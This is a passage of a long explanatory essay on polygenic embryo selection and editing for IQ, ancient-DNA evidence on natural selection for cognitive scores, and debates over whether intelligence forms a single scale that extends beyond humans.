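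The best within-family result so far comes from researchers at a company that sells its own score. They tested the score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British medical database, and 736 pairs of American children. Among the British siblings, a difference of one SD in the score went with a difference of 0.355 SDs on a short reasoning test, or 12.6% of the variance. That test has only 13 questions, and people's results on two occasions correlate at 0.61. After correcting for the tests' unreliability, the researchers got 0.448 for the two groups combined, or 20% of the variance. The correction is reasonable, since parents care about the child's ability rather than luck on one test.

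| Embryos | Expected maximum (SDs) | Gain at 10% | Gain at 12.6% | Gain at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.4 | 9.4 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.9 | 12.2 | 15.4 |

The best current estimate for ten embryos is therefore an average gain of about 7 points, and many parents would get less. Many couples have fewer than ten embryos, and some embryos do not survive the transfer. If only five of a couple's embryos would have led to a birth, the expected gain is 5.5 points.

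There is also some reason to doubt the 20%. The company kept its exact method secret, so nobody else can fully check the result, and one of the journal's three reviewers wanted to reject the paper for that reason. The uncorrected 12.6% is also close to the supposed ceiling of 14%. Either the company has found nearly all the effects of common variants, or the ceiling was too low, which is quite possible because estimates of direct effects are imprecise. In the company's favor, a score that its researchers built from public data led to the same general conclusions about siblings. The researchers had also left out data on years of schooling, which depend heavily on family circumstances. This may explain why their score lost so much less than the one in the twin study.

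### What the companies say

The founder of Nucleus answered critics by appealing to people's freedom to have information about themselves, which doesn't show that the information is accurate. Its competitor Herasight mostly accepts the scientific standard that critics demand. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* argues that customers can't judge a score unless the seller validates it properly and is open about its methods. In 2025 Herasight advertised 6 to 9 extra IQ points and accused Nucleus of misleading its customers, as Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* recounts. With the 20% predictor, a gain of 6 points takes about six embryos and 9 points takes about 22, which is more than most couples ever have.

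No authority holds sellers to that standard. There is no agreed level of accuracy that a score must reach before doctors use it on embryos, and companies face few consequences for misleading advertisements (Live Science, 2026). Polyakov (2026), in *Want a tall, smart child?*, considers the benefits probably minimal and the risks real. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reported that Herasight was screening embryos for IQ, height and longevity in May 2026, and that outside experts were still wary.

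More embryos would help, but each extra one would add less, as the table shows. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight hopes to see eggs or sperm made from ordinary body cells, which could let a couple choose from hundreds of embryos. A more radical use of the same technique would repeat the Illinois maize experiment in a dish. Scientists would choose the best embryos, make new eggs and sperm from their cells, combine those, and choose again, without waiting for each generation to grow up. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that ten rounds of picking the best of ten embryos could raise IQ by up to 130 points. Their estimate assumed far better predictors than exist now, and nobody can yet do even one round with human cells.

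### Editing them

Editing is further from use than selection. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui produced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 by injecting CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, into newly fertilized eggs. He went to prison for it. The three children were healthy six years later, according to *How to Make Superbabies*.

This method leaves about a day for editing. Once the embryo has divided, an edit may reach some cells and miss others, so testing a few cells no longer shows whether the rest were edited. Too many editing molecules also kill the cell. GeneSmith thinks about five edits are feasible now. At 0.1 points each, they would raise IQ by half a point. Even five variants worth almost a point each, about the most any common variant seems to offer, would add less than choosing among ten embryos.

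To make hundreds of edits, scientists would instead have to edit stem cells a few changes at a time, check the results, discard the damaged cells, and then turn a good cell into an embryo. Stem cells normally lose the ability to form a whole organism when they grow in a dish. In December 2023 Sergiy Velychko and colleagues reported that changing one building block of a protein used to make stem cells could largely prevent this, and that the technique seemed to work across mammals. Nobody has shown that it can produce a healthy human baby. Anomaly expects editing many genes at once to be quite a few years away.

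Experiments on livestock could settle part of the argument about additivity before anyone tries this on a child. One commenter in the LessWrong debate guessed that animal breeders would be using some of these methods within a few years. If breeders changed several hundred variants for milk yield in a single calf, they would find out within about three years whether the cow gave as much milk as expected from adding up the variants' separate effects.

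## 2006 to 2026: what DNA shows about selection on intelligence

Choosing or editing embryos could raise intelligence only because people still carry thousands of alleles that lower it. If more intelligent people have usually left more descendants, selection should have made the better alleles more common. An allele with frequency *p* adds to genetic variation in proportion to 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 when *p* is 50%, 0.02 when it is 99%, and zero when it is 100%. The variation should eventually have run out, yet genetic differences still account for about half the variation in IQ.

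In 2006 the psychologists Matthew Keller and Geoffrey Miller compared the possible answers to a similar puzzle, the persistence of heritable mental disorders. A year later Miller and two other psychologists applied the same reasoning to intelligence. Each answer makes a prediction that geneticists can check:

| Explanation | What DNA should show |
|---|---|
| Mutation load: new harmful mutations keep arriving | Many rare variants, nearly all of which lower intelligence |
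| Balancing selection: each version has some advantage of its own | Both versions common for a very long time |
| Weak selection: the alleles hardly affect fitness | Frequencies that wander at random |
| Shifting conditions: the better version depends on how people live | Trends that start, stop or reverse |
| Too little time: selection has not finished | Steady trends towards the better versions |

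Several of these may be true at once, of different alleles.

### Why variation can outlast selection

A rough calculation makes the survival of the variation less surprising. Suppose that people one SD above average in IQ have 1% more children, and that the additive heritability is 0.5. The average then rises by 0.005 SDs per generation, or 2 SDs (30 points) in the 400 generations that fit into 10,000 years. If the genetic half of the variation comes from 22,500 equally common alleles worth 0.1 points each, one such allele raises fitness by only

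1% × 0.1 ÷ 15 = 0.007%

and in all that time its share of copies goes from 50% to 50.7%. The average has risen by 30 points and the variation has hardly changed.

In a breeding population of 10,000, chance alone would typically change the frequency of such an allele by 7 percentage points, ten times as much as selection would. A geneticist who looked at one allele at a time therefore couldn't detect the selection. Across 22,500 alleles, however, the effects of chance mostly cancel out, because some alleles rise and others fall, while selection pushes them all the same way.

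So the survival of genetic differences is poor evidence that intelligence brought no advantage. But brains grew far more slowly than such selection would allow, so that selection must usually have been weaker, or something repeatedly reversed its effects.

### Broken genes

New mutations do undo some of it. At one change in 100 million copyings, the 6 billion letters of DNA that a child inherits contain around 60 new mutations. Most have no effect. A harmful one stays in the population until selection removes it, and arrivals balance removals at a frequency of roughly the mutation rate divided by the fitness cost. If mutations break a particular gene once in a million copyings, and one broken copy lowers fitness by 1%, broken versions settle at

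0.000001 ÷ 0.01 = 1 in 10,000 copies

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, searched for such mutations in 454,787 UK Biobank participants. They counted only variants found in fewer than one in 100,000 copies of a gene. People with more variants that cut a protein short had less schooling, slower reactions and lower scores on a reasoning test. The harm was greatest in genes that people can rarely do without. Eight genes had effects large enough to detect individually, and broken versions of all eight went with worse results. The 79 people with a broken copy of *KDM5B* who took the reasoning test scored 0.55 SDs lower, or about 8 IQ points.

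Other studies have found similar results. *What can rare variant genetics tell us about cognition and intellectual difficulties?* describes a study of 14,133 people in Sweden, Estonia and Finland, in which each very rare damaging mutation in an essential gene was associated with three months less education. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (Fenner, Holmans and colleagues, 2026) found lower *g* in people with such mutations among 76,783 UK Biobank participants without schizophrenia, although Chen and colleagues used the same database.

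Mutation load therefore lowers intelligence, but the mutations found so far explain very little of the difference between people, because few people carry them. Based on the effects and carrier numbers that Chen and colleagues report, broken copies of *KDM5B* account for about 0.015% of the variation in reasoning scores, and seven of the eight genes together for about 0.07%. The eighth is left out because only four people with a broken copy took the test. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than the average Briton, so the most harmful mutations are probably missing from the data. Mildly harmful mutations can also become more common than the ones in this study, and may explain more of the variation. In 2018 David Hill and colleagues studied about 20,000 Scots and attributed over half of the genetic variation in intelligence to variants that the usual DNA tests measure poorly, many of them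 probably rare.

### Older fathers

In 2012 Augustine Kong and colleagues found in Icelandic families that fathers pass on about two more new mutations for each year of their age. If mutation load lowers intelligence, children of older fathers should score slightly lower on tests. A 2009 analysis of 33,437 American children found that they did, but a reanalysis a year later attributed most of the gap to the mothers' education and the number of siblings. In 2014 a study of 2.6 million Swedes compared siblings and found more school failure among those born when the father was older. But the father is always older when a later child is born, so the effects of his age and of birth order are hard to separate.

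The effect should be tiny in any case. A father of 45 passes on about 40 more mutations than a father of 25. Only about 1.5% of DNA codes for proteins, so on average 0.6 of the 40 land there, and perhaps one in 20 of those cuts a protein short. Even if every such mutation cost 8 points, as a broken *KDM5B* does, the older father's children would lose on average

0.6 × 0.05 × 8 = 0.24 points

Ordinary differences between families could easily hide or imitate a quarter of a point, so fathers' ages can't tell us much about mutation load.

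### DNA from 15,836 ancient people

Broken genes show that selection removes harmful mutations. To find out whether it also favored common alleles that raise intelligence, geneticists need to track how the frequencies of those alleles changed over time. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) did this in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, using DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the neighboring Near East during the past 18,000 years. They reported new data for 10,016 of these people and added 6,438 living people for comparison.

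Migration makes such a study difficult. About 4,500 years ago, herders from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas spread into Europe, and the frequencies of almost all alleles there changed. Anyone who simply compared Europeans before and after would mistake this for selection on everything. The researchers therefore fitted an equation to each of 9.7 million variants:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α + *st* + *g*

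Here *p* is the allele's frequency in the population that a person belonged to, *t* is when the person lived, *s* is the strength of selection and α is a constant. The last term, *g*, is the contribution expected from the person's genetic similarity to everyone else in the sample, so it accounts for the effects of migration and chance. The test is whether the equation fits significantly better with a nonzero *s*.

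In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *David Reich*, the geneticist David Reich, who leads the laboratory behind the study, compares its data to an archipelago of small populations, each isolated for a few hundred years. If an allele becomes slightly more common in most of them, whatever their ancestry, selection is the likely cause.

Sustained selection accounted for only about 2% of the change in allele frequencies. Akbari and colleagues still identified 479 places in the genome where they were more than 99% sure it had acted, and estimated that it had acted on at least 3,800. Many of the 479 affect the immune system. Variants known to affect behavior were no more common among them than chance would predict, which fits a trait that depends on thousands of alleles with tiny effects.

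For such traits the researchers used studies of living people to calculate polygenic scores for the ancient ones. The score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 SDs per 10,000 years, with a standard error of 0.12. The score for household income rose by 1.12 SDs and the one for years of schooling by 0.63. All three trends also appeared in two further tests, one of which used only the direction of each allele's effect and not its size.

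Many alleles contributed to the rise in the three behavioral scores. The researchers had to drop between 449 and 1,056 places in the genome before the trend lost its statistical significance, whereas just ten places explain three quarters of the 1.80 SD rise in the score for light skin. Most of the rise in the behavioral scores came before about 2,000 years ago, and there has been hardly any since.

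### Could ancestry have produced the trend?

Geneticists have misread polygenic scores as evidence of selection before. In the 2010s several teams reported that selection had made northern Europeans taller than southern ones. In 2019 two groups repeated the analysis using effects estimated in a more uniform British sample, and most of the evidence disappeared. If an allele has no effect on height but is more common in the north, and northerners also eat better, a study that mixes northerners and southerners will attribute some of the extra height to the allele. Small errors in the same direction across thousands of alleles add up to what looks like selection.

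Akbari and colleagues used height to check their method. The change in the height score over time was extremely statistically significant before they corrected for ancestry, but the trend disappeared afterward.

They also recalculated the trend for years of schooling with effects estimated in East Asia. Patterns of ancestry there are unrelated to those of ancient Europe, so errors from ancestry should not correlate with changes in European DNA. The trend appeared again in all three tests, which is the best evidence that selection on these alleles was real.

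A third check used studies of families, which separate the effect of a child's own alleles from the effect of the home their parents provide. Relatives also share their ancestry, so differences in ancestry can't bias the result. The score for schooling rose in this check too, but the evidence was much weaker. If there were no trend, results at least this strong would occur 1.5% to 3% of the time. Family studies are still small. Both checks tested schooling, which has the largest studies, so they support the intelligence result only indirectly.

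The anthropologist John Hawks welcomed the study because he had argued in 2007 that human evolution had sped up. But in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, he calls the polygenic results the study's most controversial part. A variant in a polygenic score is often just a marker that people tend to inherit together with the variant that affects the trait. The two may have occurred together less often in the Bronze Age than they do in Britain today, which would make the score less accurate for Bronze Age people. This should normally obscure a trend rather than create one, so it casts more doubt on the trend's size than on its existence. Hawks also points out that the method assumes constant selection and will miss alleles whose advantage came and went.

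Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) reached a different result from Akbari and colleagues on a related trait, type 2 diabetes. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, they studied 7,244 people from five regions of the world. Their main test of complex traits avoided the problem of ancestry by leaving out the population in which the effects had been estimated. Alleles for type 2 diabetes had stayed closer to their predicted frequencies than expected by chance, a sign that selection was keeping the trait stable, whereas Akbari and colleagues found those alleles declining. Both could be right, because Colbran and colleagues pooled several regions and Akbari and colleagues looked at only one. Colbran and colleagues did not test any cognitive trait, but they consider it unresolved how accurately anyone can identify large numbers of weakly selected alleles.

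### What selection was favoring

The score could also have risen for reasons other than intelligence. We have no IQ scores from the Bronze Age, and the alleles in the score affect many other traits. The Broad Institute, one of the institutions involved, acknowledges in its announcement, *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, that the analysis can't show what made a variant useful when it first arose.

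Selection on metabolism is one possible explanation for the rise in the intelligence score. The score for body fat fell by 1.04 SDs per 10,000 years, and the alleles behind the decline in diabetes-related traits overlap heavily with those associated with high intelligence scores. If selection favored leaner people after farming changed what people ate, it would also have raised the intelligence score.

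Reich suspects that selection acted on a general tendency to plan ahead and put off rewards, which could affect schooling, income, weight and the age at which people have children. The score for income rose more than the score for intelligence, which fits his idea, but the scores differ in accuracy, so the comparison is rough. When Akbari and colleagues split the schooling score into cognitive and non-cognitive parts, both had risen, and they could not distinguish the two trends.

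They found no trend in the score for brain volume, but this doesn't show that the alleles under selection had nothing to do with brains. The genetic correlation between brain volume and schooling is only 0.26, so a rise of 0.63 SDs in the schooling score should have raised the brain volume score by about 0.16 SDs. If the standard error was about 0.13, as it is for most of the study's other scores, the researchers would probably have missed a rise that small.

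### Iceland in the twentieth century

The trend has reversed in at least one modern population. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) calculated a polygenic score for schooling in 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. The average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade.

The reason was childbearing. Women whose score was one SD higher had their first child seven months later and had 0.084 fewer children, out of an average of 2.84. A mother passes on half her DNA, so her side of the family contributes a change of

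(−0.084 ÷ 2) ÷ 2.84 = −0.015 SDs per generation

Fathers added a smaller amount, and having children later added a little more because it means fewer generations per century. Early births made most of the difference. Without the children born to mothers aged 21 or younger, women's scores no longer predicted how many children they had. Higher scores predicted fewer children even among women who had left school at the minimum age, so time at university doesn't fully explain the pattern.

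The raw data suggested a decline almost twice as fast. But Icelanders with high scores live longer, so more of them had survived to give a DNA sample in old age, which made the average score of older generations look higher than it was. Kong and colleagues avoided most of this error by looking at people born since 1940, and a separate calculation based on how many children people had gave a similar result.

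A decline of 0.010 SDs per decade is about 16 times as fast as the ancient rise in the schooling score. If it continued, it would cancel 10,000 years of gains in a little over six centuries. This comparison is only approximate because the two studies used different scores. The researchers do not expect the direction of selection to be permanent, because it depends on how a society combines education with having children. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection on education even worked in opposite directions in men and women, as it had in several Nordic populations.

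### From scores to IQ points

In Iceland, one SD of the score went with 3.8 IQ points, so the measured decline comes to 0.038 points per decade. But the score captured only 3.74% of the variation in schooling. Kong and colleagues assumed that all genetic influences together account for 30% and that the unmeasured ones behave like the measured ones. The loss is then

0.038 × 30 ÷ 3.74 = 0.30 points per decade

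The Flynn effect was about ten times as large and went the other way, so nobody would have noticed the decline from test results.

The same reasoning shows how little we know about the size of the ancient change. Suppose that the score explains 5% of the variation in IQ among living people. A rise of 0.74 SDs in the score is then worth

0.74 × √0.05 × 15 = 2.5 points

If genes account for 50% of the variation and the unmeasured alleles changed in the same way, the estimated rise becomes 2.5 × 50 ÷ 5 = 25 points. The ancient DNA is therefore compatible with a rise in inherited ability of 2.5 or 25 points, or with no rise if selection was acting on metabolism or patience instead.

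### Alleles that may make birth harder

Some alleles may have stopped spreading because they also had drawbacks. In *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026) studied stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. These stretches make up less than 0.1% of the genome. In 350 American children, alleles there predicted language skills but not nonverbal IQ. In 3,244 ancient people from Europe and its surroundings, the genetic score for general cognition rose over time, but the part contributed by these stretches stayed level.

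The researchers suggest balancing selection. They found that both alleles at a site are common unusually often in these stretches, and that children with more of the language-related alleles tended to have larger heads and more complications at birth. The obstetrical dilemma would then have kept these alleles from spreading to everyone.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak. A sample of 350 is small for a polygenic score. Among 5,625 other American children, the same alleles barely predicted memory for spoken words and did not predict vocabulary or reading. To connect the alleles with birth complications, Casten and colleagues combined many measurements in whatever way gave the strongest correlation, and they rightly warn against taking the size of that correlation at face value. The score would also have stayed level if these alleles had not affected fitness.

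### An optimum that moved

The score rose for thousands of years in populations with different ancestries. This is strong evidence against the view that natural selection had long since brought human intelligence to a fixed optimum, because the score should then have had no lasting trend. Whatever the score measures, people 10,000 years ago had less of it than would have left the most descendants in the societies that followed.

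It is much weaker evidence that selection could have continued to raise intelligence. Akbari and colleagues cite theoretical work in which, when conditions change and the best level of a trait shifts, the population moves towards the new level in about 100 generations, or some 2,900 years, and then stays near it. According to Reich, selection on the intelligence score was strongest between about 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, when people in the region had begun to live more densely and closer to their animals, and then stopped. This pattern would be expected if the population had reached a new best level, beyond which any further rise might have left people with fewer descendants overall.

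Other alleles in the study also suggest that conditions kept changing. One that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost nothing to about 9% of copies by 3,000 years ago and has since fallen to about 3%. About a third of the alleles that selection has recently favored are the original versions, which must have become less common at some earlier time. Another third are some ten times older than they would be if they had always spread at their recent speed. At most, the remaining third look like new mutations that have been spreading ever since they arose and have not had time to become universal.

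Shifting conditions therefore has the best direct support of the five explanations for why people still differ, with mutation load second. Neither implies a ceiling on intelligence. The optimum is only the level that leaves the most descendants in a particular society, and in Iceland, the difference between having children at 20 and at 30 was enough to change the direction of selection.

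## 2007 to 2026: whether intelligence is one scale that continues past humans

Natural selection favors brains that help leave more descendants, and IQ tests compare people with one another. Neither provides a scale that could measure a different kind of mind. Since 2007, computer scientists have tried to define such a scale, and critics have answered that there is no single quantity for it to measure. Some critics also conclude that no mind could be far above the human level, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

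### A score for any agent

The most thorough attempt was *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter. They looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common and settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

In their framework, an agent is anything that perceives and acts, and an environment returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent gets a dollar for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

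The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ whose behavior a computer program could generate. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which by definition never exceeds 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

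There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give the simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. IQ tests rely on it too. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for *k* = 5. The tester marks 58 wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated.

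The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. One that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards does better, and one that also plans ahead does better still. In one test game, an agent earns a small reward each turn it rests at the foot of a playground slide, while climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down. Over two turns, an agent that looks one step ahead earns more than five times as much as one that rests. The chess computer Deep Blue ranks below the agent with the table because it can only play chess.

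Legg and Hutter's scale extends past humans. AIXI, a hypothetical agent that weighs every computable environment and every possible future before each action, is at the top, though no computer could run it. Much of the human brain is specialized for human senses, so Legg and Hutter wondered whether a person would score much higher than some learning programs.

### Simple in which language?

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding *K* requires showing that no shorter program does the same job, and there is no general method for determining what every shorter program would eventually do. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to get round this by testing agents on a sample of environments. Legg and Hutter reasonably defend the score as a definition by comparing the problem to randomness, which has an exact definition even though no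 test can prove that a sequence is random.

A worse problem is that *K* depends on the "reference machine", the computer that runs the programs, just as the difficulty of test questions made from random programs depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice can matter if any machine is allowed. It considers machines on which one peculiar world has a very short program. Suppose that in this world an agent whose first move is to do nothing gets full reward forever, and every other agent gets none. If the world has 99.9% of the weight, the idle agent scores above 0.999, and a brilliant agent that starts by doing something scores below 0.001. Depending on the machine, any program can score near the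 top and AIXI can score near the bottom.

Nobody has found a satisfactory test for ruling out such machines as unnatural. If we require the machine to be easy to simulate on a standard one, we still have to choose the standard. Measures based on most ordinary programming languages would probably still rank a learning program above a random one. The choice of language becomes a problem for finer comparisons and for estimates of how many times more intelligent a machine is than a person.

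The preference for simplicity is also open to doubt. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but does not accept Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its results in environments of up to 100 bits. Some such cutoff must exist because the weights add up to at most 1, though it needn't be 100 bits on every machine. The cutoff is a problem for comparing people with more intelligent minds, since the two would presumably differ most on complicated problems.

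### From a mouse to Einstein

A less formal argument for a scale compares people with animals. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people picture intelligence as running from a dull person to Einstein. On a scale that began with a mouse and went through a chimpanzee, he said, the two humans would be almost at the same point, with a lot of room above them. Bostrom drew a similar scale in *Superintelligence*.

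Yudkowsky argued partly from genetics. A complicated organ needs many genes that work together, and sexual reproduction shuffles genes every generation. Nearly everyone must therefore carry the same basic design for a brain, or children would inherit fragments of incompatible designs. By this reasoning, Einstein's brain was a slight variation on the shared design.

That is right about the design, but the distances on the scale depend on the task. In language, which almost every child learns and no chimpanzee does, the average person is next to Einstein and far above the chimpanzee, but in discovering the general theory of relativity, the average person is next to the chimpanzee. The evidence from machines is also mixed. Chess programs took about 30 years to go from beating an amateur in a tournament (1967) to beating the world champion (1997), which makes the human range look wide, but in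 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, crossed the whole range in three days.

The argument shows that there is no reason for a scale of intelligence to end at Einstein, but it can't establish how much room there is above him or that intelligence can be measured on a single scale.

### Many dimensions

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks intelligence is many kinds of thinking that each species combines in its own way, so species cannot be ranked on a single scale. Kelly (2017) challenges anyone to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, and that future machines will be different from us rather than above us.

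The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the case more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They imagine someone who lists every type of mental task, decides how much each should count, and combines the results into one number. Someone else could choose equally reasonable weights and get a very different number.

A small invented example shows how much this matters, and also where it stops mattering:

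| | Mathematics | Persuasion | Equal weights | Mathematics counts 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Mind B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Mind C | 10 | 7 | 8.5 | 9.1 |

Whether A or B is more intelligent depends on the weights, and the question may have no right answer. But C ranks first under any weights because it is better at both. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes the point with baseball. Playing center field takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting, and no single number sums up these skills. Yet every major-league center fielder is far better at the position than its author, because they are better at every one of the skills. "Smarter than humans" can therefore still mean something even if Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions.

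A reader of the post objected that everyone knows which skills make a center fielder, whereas nobody has a complete list for intelligence. This is a real difficulty, because a long enough list will always include something the weaker mind does better, such as remembering where acorns are buried. But a complete list is unnecessary. Squirrels beat people at that kind of memory, and people still decide whether the forest is cut down. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, another reply to Kelly, proposes counting only the skills that help a mind to predict and influence the world. Choosing those skills is partly a matter of judgment, but they would surely include science, engineering, planning and persuasion. A mind far better than any person at all of these would be far above the human level in the sense that most people care about, even if it lacked some other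 human skills.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider such a mind unlikely. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with failures that few people would make. For example, an image classifier may label most photographs correctly but mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They sensibly warn against concluding too much from such failures, because optical illusions fool people just as absurdly and nobody thinks this makes people unintelligent. For the same reason, a machine's high score on an IQ test is weak evidence of what else it can do. But their expectation that people will keep some advantages is a forecast about how engineers will build machines. It doesn't follow from the lack of a single scale, since a mind with very uneven abilities could still be better than us at everything on the list.

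### The no-free-lunch theorem

A broader objection is that no mind could be better at everything, because being good at some problems always means being bad at others. People who argue this often cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorems state that if every possible problem is equally likely, all methods of solving problems do equally well on average.

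To see why, suppose that someone has to guess each of ten coin tosses after seeing the earlier ones. There are 1,024 possible sequences. Whatever rule the person follows, all ten guesses are right for exactly one sequence, all ten are wrong for exactly one, and five are right for 252. "Always guess heads" gets every toss right if the sequence is ten heads and every toss wrong if it is ten tails. A cleverer rule succeeds and fails on different sequences, but the totals are the same. If all the sequences are equally likely, no rule is better than any other.

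The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that all sequences are equally likely, which isn't true of the real world. If it were, a thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another. Patterns would also hardly ever appear, since fewer than one in 10²⁹ of the possible sequences of 1,000 tosses can be produced by a program at least 10% shorter than the sequence itself. Food, weather and enemies have been far more predictable than that for as long as there have been animals. If the theorem applied to life on Earth, a human brain would be no more useful than a lizard's, or than no brain at all. The theorem doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, because that measure doesn't weight all environments equally. Their weights may still be wrong, but anyone who cites the theorem against a scale of intelligence has to explain why all problems should count the same.

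The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, published his answer to one person who had cited it. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) describes a ladder of methods for predicting coins. On the bottom rung is a rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It is ideal for one particular coin and poor for most others. The next is Laplace's rule, which after *M* heads and *N* tails gives the next head a probability of

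(*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2)

Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and at about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. It soon predicts nearly as well as the first rule on the coin that the first rule fits, and it also works for coins with any other bias. But if the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule only reflects that tails are twice as common as heads. Someone who uses it to guess will be right two times in three, whereas a person who isn't using the rule spots the pattern and is right every time.

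A scale that ranks minds by the patterns they can find continues past humans. A few lines of code can generate coin tosses that look random to people, although a fixed rule determines each one from the last. A mind that could find the rule would predict every toss. AIXI predicts using Solomonoff induction, which would do this by considering all possible programs and giving more weight to short ones. No machine can do this in full, but any machine that found all the patterns people can, and more, would be above us on this scale.

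### Trade-offs in practice

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel accepts that the theorem depends on counting all problems equally, and bases his argument on evolution instead. In a 2017 essay, later republished in The Intrinsic Perspective, he asks readers to imagine a superorganism that is fitter in every environment than the organisms that live there now. It would have to breed faster than bacteria, stand more heat than the microbes in deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel thinks that such a creature can be defined but couldn't exist, and that the same is true of superintelligence, because every change that helps a brain with some problems makes it worse at others. In a study he cites, researchers tested simple programs on a range of computer games, and none did well at all of them.

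Hoel's comparison sets the bar too high. His superorganism has to beat every species at its own specialty, which corresponds to a mind that beats every specialized program at its own task. To be far above the human level, a mind only has to beat one species, humans. Invasive species often beat a native species in the very habitat where the native species evolved, and drive it out.

The evidence from people also fits Hoel's principle badly. If strength in one mental ability usually weakened others, people who were good at one would tend to be bad at others, but researchers have found the opposite in a century of testing. *There are no free lunches* argues that the trade-offs in brains come largely from biology, such as the energy neurons use and the need to get along with other members of a group. It adds that a machine could switch its methods on and off to suit the task. A person can't turn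 down an excellent memory when it gets in the way of original ideas.

Kelly makes the related argument that intelligence must have a limit because no physical quantity is infinite, and that nobody has shown that this limit is above the human level. The best reply, from one of Hoel's readers, is that speed is limited too, by the speed of light, and it would be odd to infer that nothing can go much faster than a person can run. Trade-offs become unavoidable only for a mind that is already as good as its materials allow. The evidence on neurons, food and childbirth gives no reason to think that human brains have reached that point, let alone that machines would reach their own limit at the same level.

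Hoel still thinks true superintelligence is impossible, but he has since granted that single programs can now do well at many tasks without the switching between specialized parts that he had described. He expects to see general AI equivalent to a human in his lifetime.

### Intelligence in its situation

François Chollet, who created the programming tool Keras, argued in 2017 that intelligence makes sense only in a particular situation. A human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without other people never fully develop human abilities. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that the bottleneck on human intelligence is currently our environment, not our brain. On this view, most of what makes people capable is in libraries, tools and other people, so a better brain by itself would achieve little.

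Much of this is true. People 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people now, and they couldn't have built a radio. But a chimpanzee that grows up in a human home, with all the same books, doesn't learn algebra. Culture is useful only to a brain that can absorb it, and a better brain might absorb more. Yudkowsky adds in his reply that people have walked on the Moon, where none of their ancestors ever lived. The Moon differs from the savanna in almost every detail, but experience was still a good enough guide to what would happen next.

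In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) Chollet proposed a measure of his own. He pointed out that skill is a poor sign of intelligence, because a programmer can give a machine any amount of it in advance, or let the machine practice for as long as it likes. He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, a system scores

difficulty of what it learned ÷ (what it knew already + the experience it needed)

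averaged over a range of tasks, where a task counts as difficult if it differs greatly from what the system has met before.

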